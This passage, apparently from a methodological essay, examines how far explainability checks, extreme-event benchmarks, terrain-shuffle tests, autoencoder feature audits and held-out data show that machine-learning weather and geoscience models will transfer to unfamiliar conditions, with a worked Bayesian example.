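According to Oh and Jin, the argument still applies when researchers build known causes into the model. If researchers allow only models that follow a certain causal chain, a faithful explanation may well describe that chain correctly, but the researchers supplied it. The chain also doesn't determine how the model carries out each step.

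Oh and Jin do allow explanations a weaker use, suggesting hypotheses about how the phenomenon might work. Even this needs outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from a better-understood system, or an experiment that could test the idea. A relevance map that matches the Niño3.4 region has some of that support, because the region comes from climatology and not from the network. The first check is therefore stronger than the reasoning they criticise. But it only compares locations, so it can't distinguish a network that uses the Pacific's own temperature from one that uses the contrast with the rest of the tropics.

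### Record-breaking weather

AI weather models have now gone through several large tests on extreme events. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on weather from 2018 and 2020 that broke local records. A record was counted whenever a grid cell was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the models' training period. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, though one heatwave can account for thousands of them.

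Across all weather, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The models also tended to fail on the same events, so agreement between them would have been falsely reassuring.

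Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 40°C, so it will never predict a record, even with all the available information. A single run of a physics-based model will give one of the two possible temperatures. A fairer test compares ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes.

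This comparison covered heat over land in 2022 and used two AI ensembles and the European Centre's physics-based one. The AI ensembles gave better probabilities for record heat than the physics-based ensemble at every lead time. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to about the AI ensembles' level, but its probabilities for record heat were still worse.

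Smoothing towards the average probably doesn't explain all of HRES's success on records. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the average of the physics-based ensemble on more than 80% of records. If the difference were only chance, HRES would have been warmer about half the time. Its finer grid may have helped. Their study covers only heat, so it doesn't show whether AI ensembles do better on record cold and wind.

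A local record may still resemble weather elsewhere in a network's training data. London reached record temperatures in July 2022, but Madrid had been that hot before, and a network trained on the whole globe may be able to apply what it learned in one place to another. Zhang and colleagues mention that the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 may have resembled earlier extremes elsewhere, which could explain why GraphCast forecast it well.

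A model can succeed on one aspect of an extreme event and fail on another. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones from years after the AI models' training. One AI ensemble, FGN, gave more probability to the storm's true position than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But FGN underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. This may be partly because FGN was first trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also makes cyclone winds too weak. FGN was then trained further on data with stronger winds, but its wind speeds stayed close to those in ERA5.

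None of these studies ran the two checks on its models, so they can't show how well passing the checks predicts success on unfamiliar problems. They do show that good average accuracy is a poor guide to performance on extremes, which depends on the type of model, the event and the quantity being forecast.

### Terrain in the wrong place

*GeoPhysAdapter* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), a study of landslides, comes closer to testing the inference directly, because it ran a form of the shuffle test on events the model had not seen. It starts with a network that marks possible landslides in satellite images. A second model then uses the terrain, changes in colour and the first network's confidence to remove marked patches that look like false alarms. The researchers measured how much this improved the intersection over union with the true landslides, which was 0.218 before the correction.

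They then gave the second model misplaced terrain, which left the satellite image intact but broke its link with the ground beneath it. In the main experiment on 55 events, each event's patches were scored by a model not trained on that event, but the researchers had developed the method using the same events. For a stricter test, they fixed all the settings, fitted the model to 26 events and ran it once on the other 29.

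| Terrain | Gain, main experiment | Gain, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct position | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Shifted by 320 m | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Shifted by 640 m | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Taken from another event | 0.008 | 0.014 |

In both experiments, the gain shrank as the terrain became less accurate, so the model was using the position of real slopes and valleys, and this helped on landslides it had not seen. But in the stricter test, about half of the gain remained even when the terrain came from a different event. Liu and colleagues attribute this half to a general ability to review patches that doesn't depend on correct terrain.

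The part of the gain that depended on correct terrain carried over less well. The total gain in the stricter test was 86% of the gain in the main experiment, but the advantage of correct terrain over terrain shifted by 320 m fell from 0.016 to 0.006. The 0.006 figure comes from fewer events and a model fitted to less data, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Even so, someone who looked only at the total gain would have overestimated how well the terrain-dependent part carried over. The researchers had also seen the labels of those 29 events earlier in the project, so the stricter test was not completely fresh.

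The result for soil data was more worrying. In a separate test of where landslides tend to occur, adding soil properties improved the predictions slightly. Soil also passed a swap test, since data from the right event worked better than data from another event. But adding soil brought no improvement on 92 independent events, where the ranking score changed by −0.004, compared with +0.014 before. The new data therefore don't support relying on soil, though they don't prove that it is useless elsewhere, because the 95% interval, from −0.100 to +0.095, includes the original gain.

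### Accurate models with unfamiliar workings

It would also be a mistake to reject a model because part of it has no physical meaning. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split GraphCast's internal state into learned features. GraphCast does its calculations on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe. Most features moved with the input weather when it was rotated to different longitudes, but six stayed at the same mesh points.

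Removing one of these six features raised the forecast error in a standard measure of the large-scale flow by 19% after 48 hours, averaged over six starting dates in 2020. Removing another feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Many of the mesh features mattered much less, especially those that covered small areas. Some of the 19% increase may have come from putting later layers into a state they had never been in, since the first feature is normally active whatever the weather.

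To judge whether relying on an odd feature is dangerous, a researcher has to ask whether the new problem will change that feature. The laterality markers stopped being useful because other hospitals used different ones. A feature tied to GraphCast's mesh might also be called a shortcut, but it could keep working in a heatwave or a hurricane because the mesh stays the same. It would be much more likely to fail on a different mesh.

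Physical labels were an equally unreliable guide to what would carry over between storms. Gu and Last found one feature associated with convection and another with low-level rotation, and suppressing either one weakened GraphCast's predicted cyclones. Strengthening them reduced the error in central pressure for most of seven storms, by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for rotation, when the researchers chose the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they instead chose each storm's strength using only the other six, the median error was 2.5 hPa with the rotation feature and 7.4 hPa with the convection feature, compared with about 6.5 hPa for the unmodified forecasts. The convection correction no longer helped, although convection is just as central to how cyclones grow.

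A more accurate model can even be less physically realistic. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the weather backwards in time. Equations for a system with friction and mixing quickly break down when run in reverse, but the network's predictions of the past were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for predictions of the future. They also ran the four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. In the version with one-hour steps, small disturbances grew at a rate closer to that in a physical model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the version with 24-hour steps.

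Their explanation is that training on coarse data teaches a network how small, fast processes affect large ones without the rapid error growth that the small processes cause. The result is consistent with the gap between forecast skill and correct sensitivities in Lorenz-63. A network that learned the effect of small-scale processes in today's climate could also be wrong about the 2060s if that effect changes.

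### How much a pass should change the forecaster's mind

The value of a pass depends on how often networks that won't transfer also pass. Suppose the forecaster has 100 candidate networks, half of which would transfer to the unfamiliar problem, and that 90% of that half pass both checks, as do 60% of the rest.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will transfer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Won't transfer | 30 | 20 | 50 |

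Of the 75 networks that pass, 45 will transfer, which is 60%. A pass has therefore raised the forecaster's confidence only from 50% to 60%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{transfer} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{no transfer} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5$$

She should change her confidence more after a failure than after a pass. Only 5 of the 25 networks that fail will transfer, so a failure should lower her confidence from 50% to 20%. Her confidence after a pass also depends on how many such networks transfer in general. If only 20% do, a pass raises the figure to 27%.

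These percentages are invented, and measuring the real ones would require putting many networks through both checks and then testing them on an unfamiliar problem. But a high pass rate among networks that fail to transfer is plausible. A network will pass if it has learned the wrong relation in the right region, or if it works now but will later be applied to a changed climate or to inputs outside the range it was trained on.

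The forecaster can make a pass stronger evidence by making the checks harder to pass for the wrong reasons. If fair null maps and a better shuffle cut the pass rate from 60% to 30% among networks that won't transfer, while those that will transfer still pass 90% of the time, a pass raises her confidence in transfer to 75%. Repeating much the same check on the same data adds less, because a network that passed once for a bad reason will probably pass again for the same reason.

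She could also test the network on a group of years unlike any in its training data. If 80% of the networks that transfer pass this test and only 20% of the others do, passing multiplies the odds that her network transfers by 4. That would raise her confidence from 60% after the original checks to 86%, provided that the new test doesn't share their weaknesses.

### Tests that add more

The most direct way to get such evidence is to test the model on a whole region, event or physical regime excluded from training. Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, did this for a network that estimates the masses of galaxy clusters from X-ray measurements. They trained it on clusters from Magneticum, a simulation of the universe, and tested it on clusters from IllustrisTNG, a simulation that treats gas, stars and black holes differently. The network improved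 the estimates by 17% on Magneticum but did 40% worse on IllustrisTNG. The differences between the data sets were subtle enough that astronomers could easily have missed them.

Two attempts to make the network more adaptable didn't solve the problem. Adding variation to the training data gave similar results. A more elaborate design made the network's internal representations of the two simulations overlap, but its estimates were consistently worse than those from a simple formula. Making a network represent new data much as it represents its training data therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers will be right.

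The held-out group should resemble the problem the forecaster is concerned about. If she is worried about stronger El Niños, she can train the network on autumns with a Pacific anomaly below 1.5°C and test it on the warmer ones. She can hold out the latest decades to test it for a warmer ocean, or hold out each coast in turn to test it for a different coast. The observations contain only a few strong El Niños, so she'll probably need climate simulations as well, preferably from a climate model not used in training. She should choose the groups before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a favourable split afterwards.

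Holding out data won't help if a shortcut also works in the held-out group, as patients' posture did in the X-ray study. The forecaster has to break the correlation she suspects. Suppose the Indian Ocean warmed whenever the Pacific did in the training years. She can use a climate model to simulate 100 years with a warm Pacific and a cool Indian Ocean, then give the ocean maps to the network. If the network predicts a wet winter in 80 of those years, it is mostly relying on the Pacific, and if it does so in 15, it is mostly relying on the Indian Ocean. She can then use the simulated rainfall to test separately which ocean it should rely on.

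She should also repeat both checks on the new data, because a network may rely on different regions when conditions change. Before the rainfall records exist, she can compute relevance maps and measure how much the network's outputs change when she shuffles the new input maps. She needs the records to measure how much accuracy the network loses from shuffling.

Suppose accuracy falls from 75% on familiar years to 55% on new ones. If the Niño3.4 region's share of relevance stays at 35% and shuffling still changes the outputs as much as before, the network is probably still using El Niño. The likely causes are then that it learned the wrong relation between El Niño and the target, that the relation has changed, or that the input is outside the range it was trained on. Plotting the errors against the size of the Pacific anomaly would help distinguish these causes. If the region's share falls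 to 12%, the network is relying more on other parts of the ocean, and those are the places to check for a shortcut.

A model that produces whole weather maps allows a more detailed physical comparison. In *ExtremePhysBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose 820 extreme events from 2022 to 2025 before evaluating any model. For each event, they calculated physical quantities from the forecast and from ERA5, such as the circulation around a cyclone's centre and the warmth of its core, and scored the agreement out of 100. For one cyclone, Meari, two forecasts had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 weather variables, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. ERA5 is an imperfect reference for cyclones, so a high score means that a forecast resembles ERA5's reconstruction, including its weak winds.
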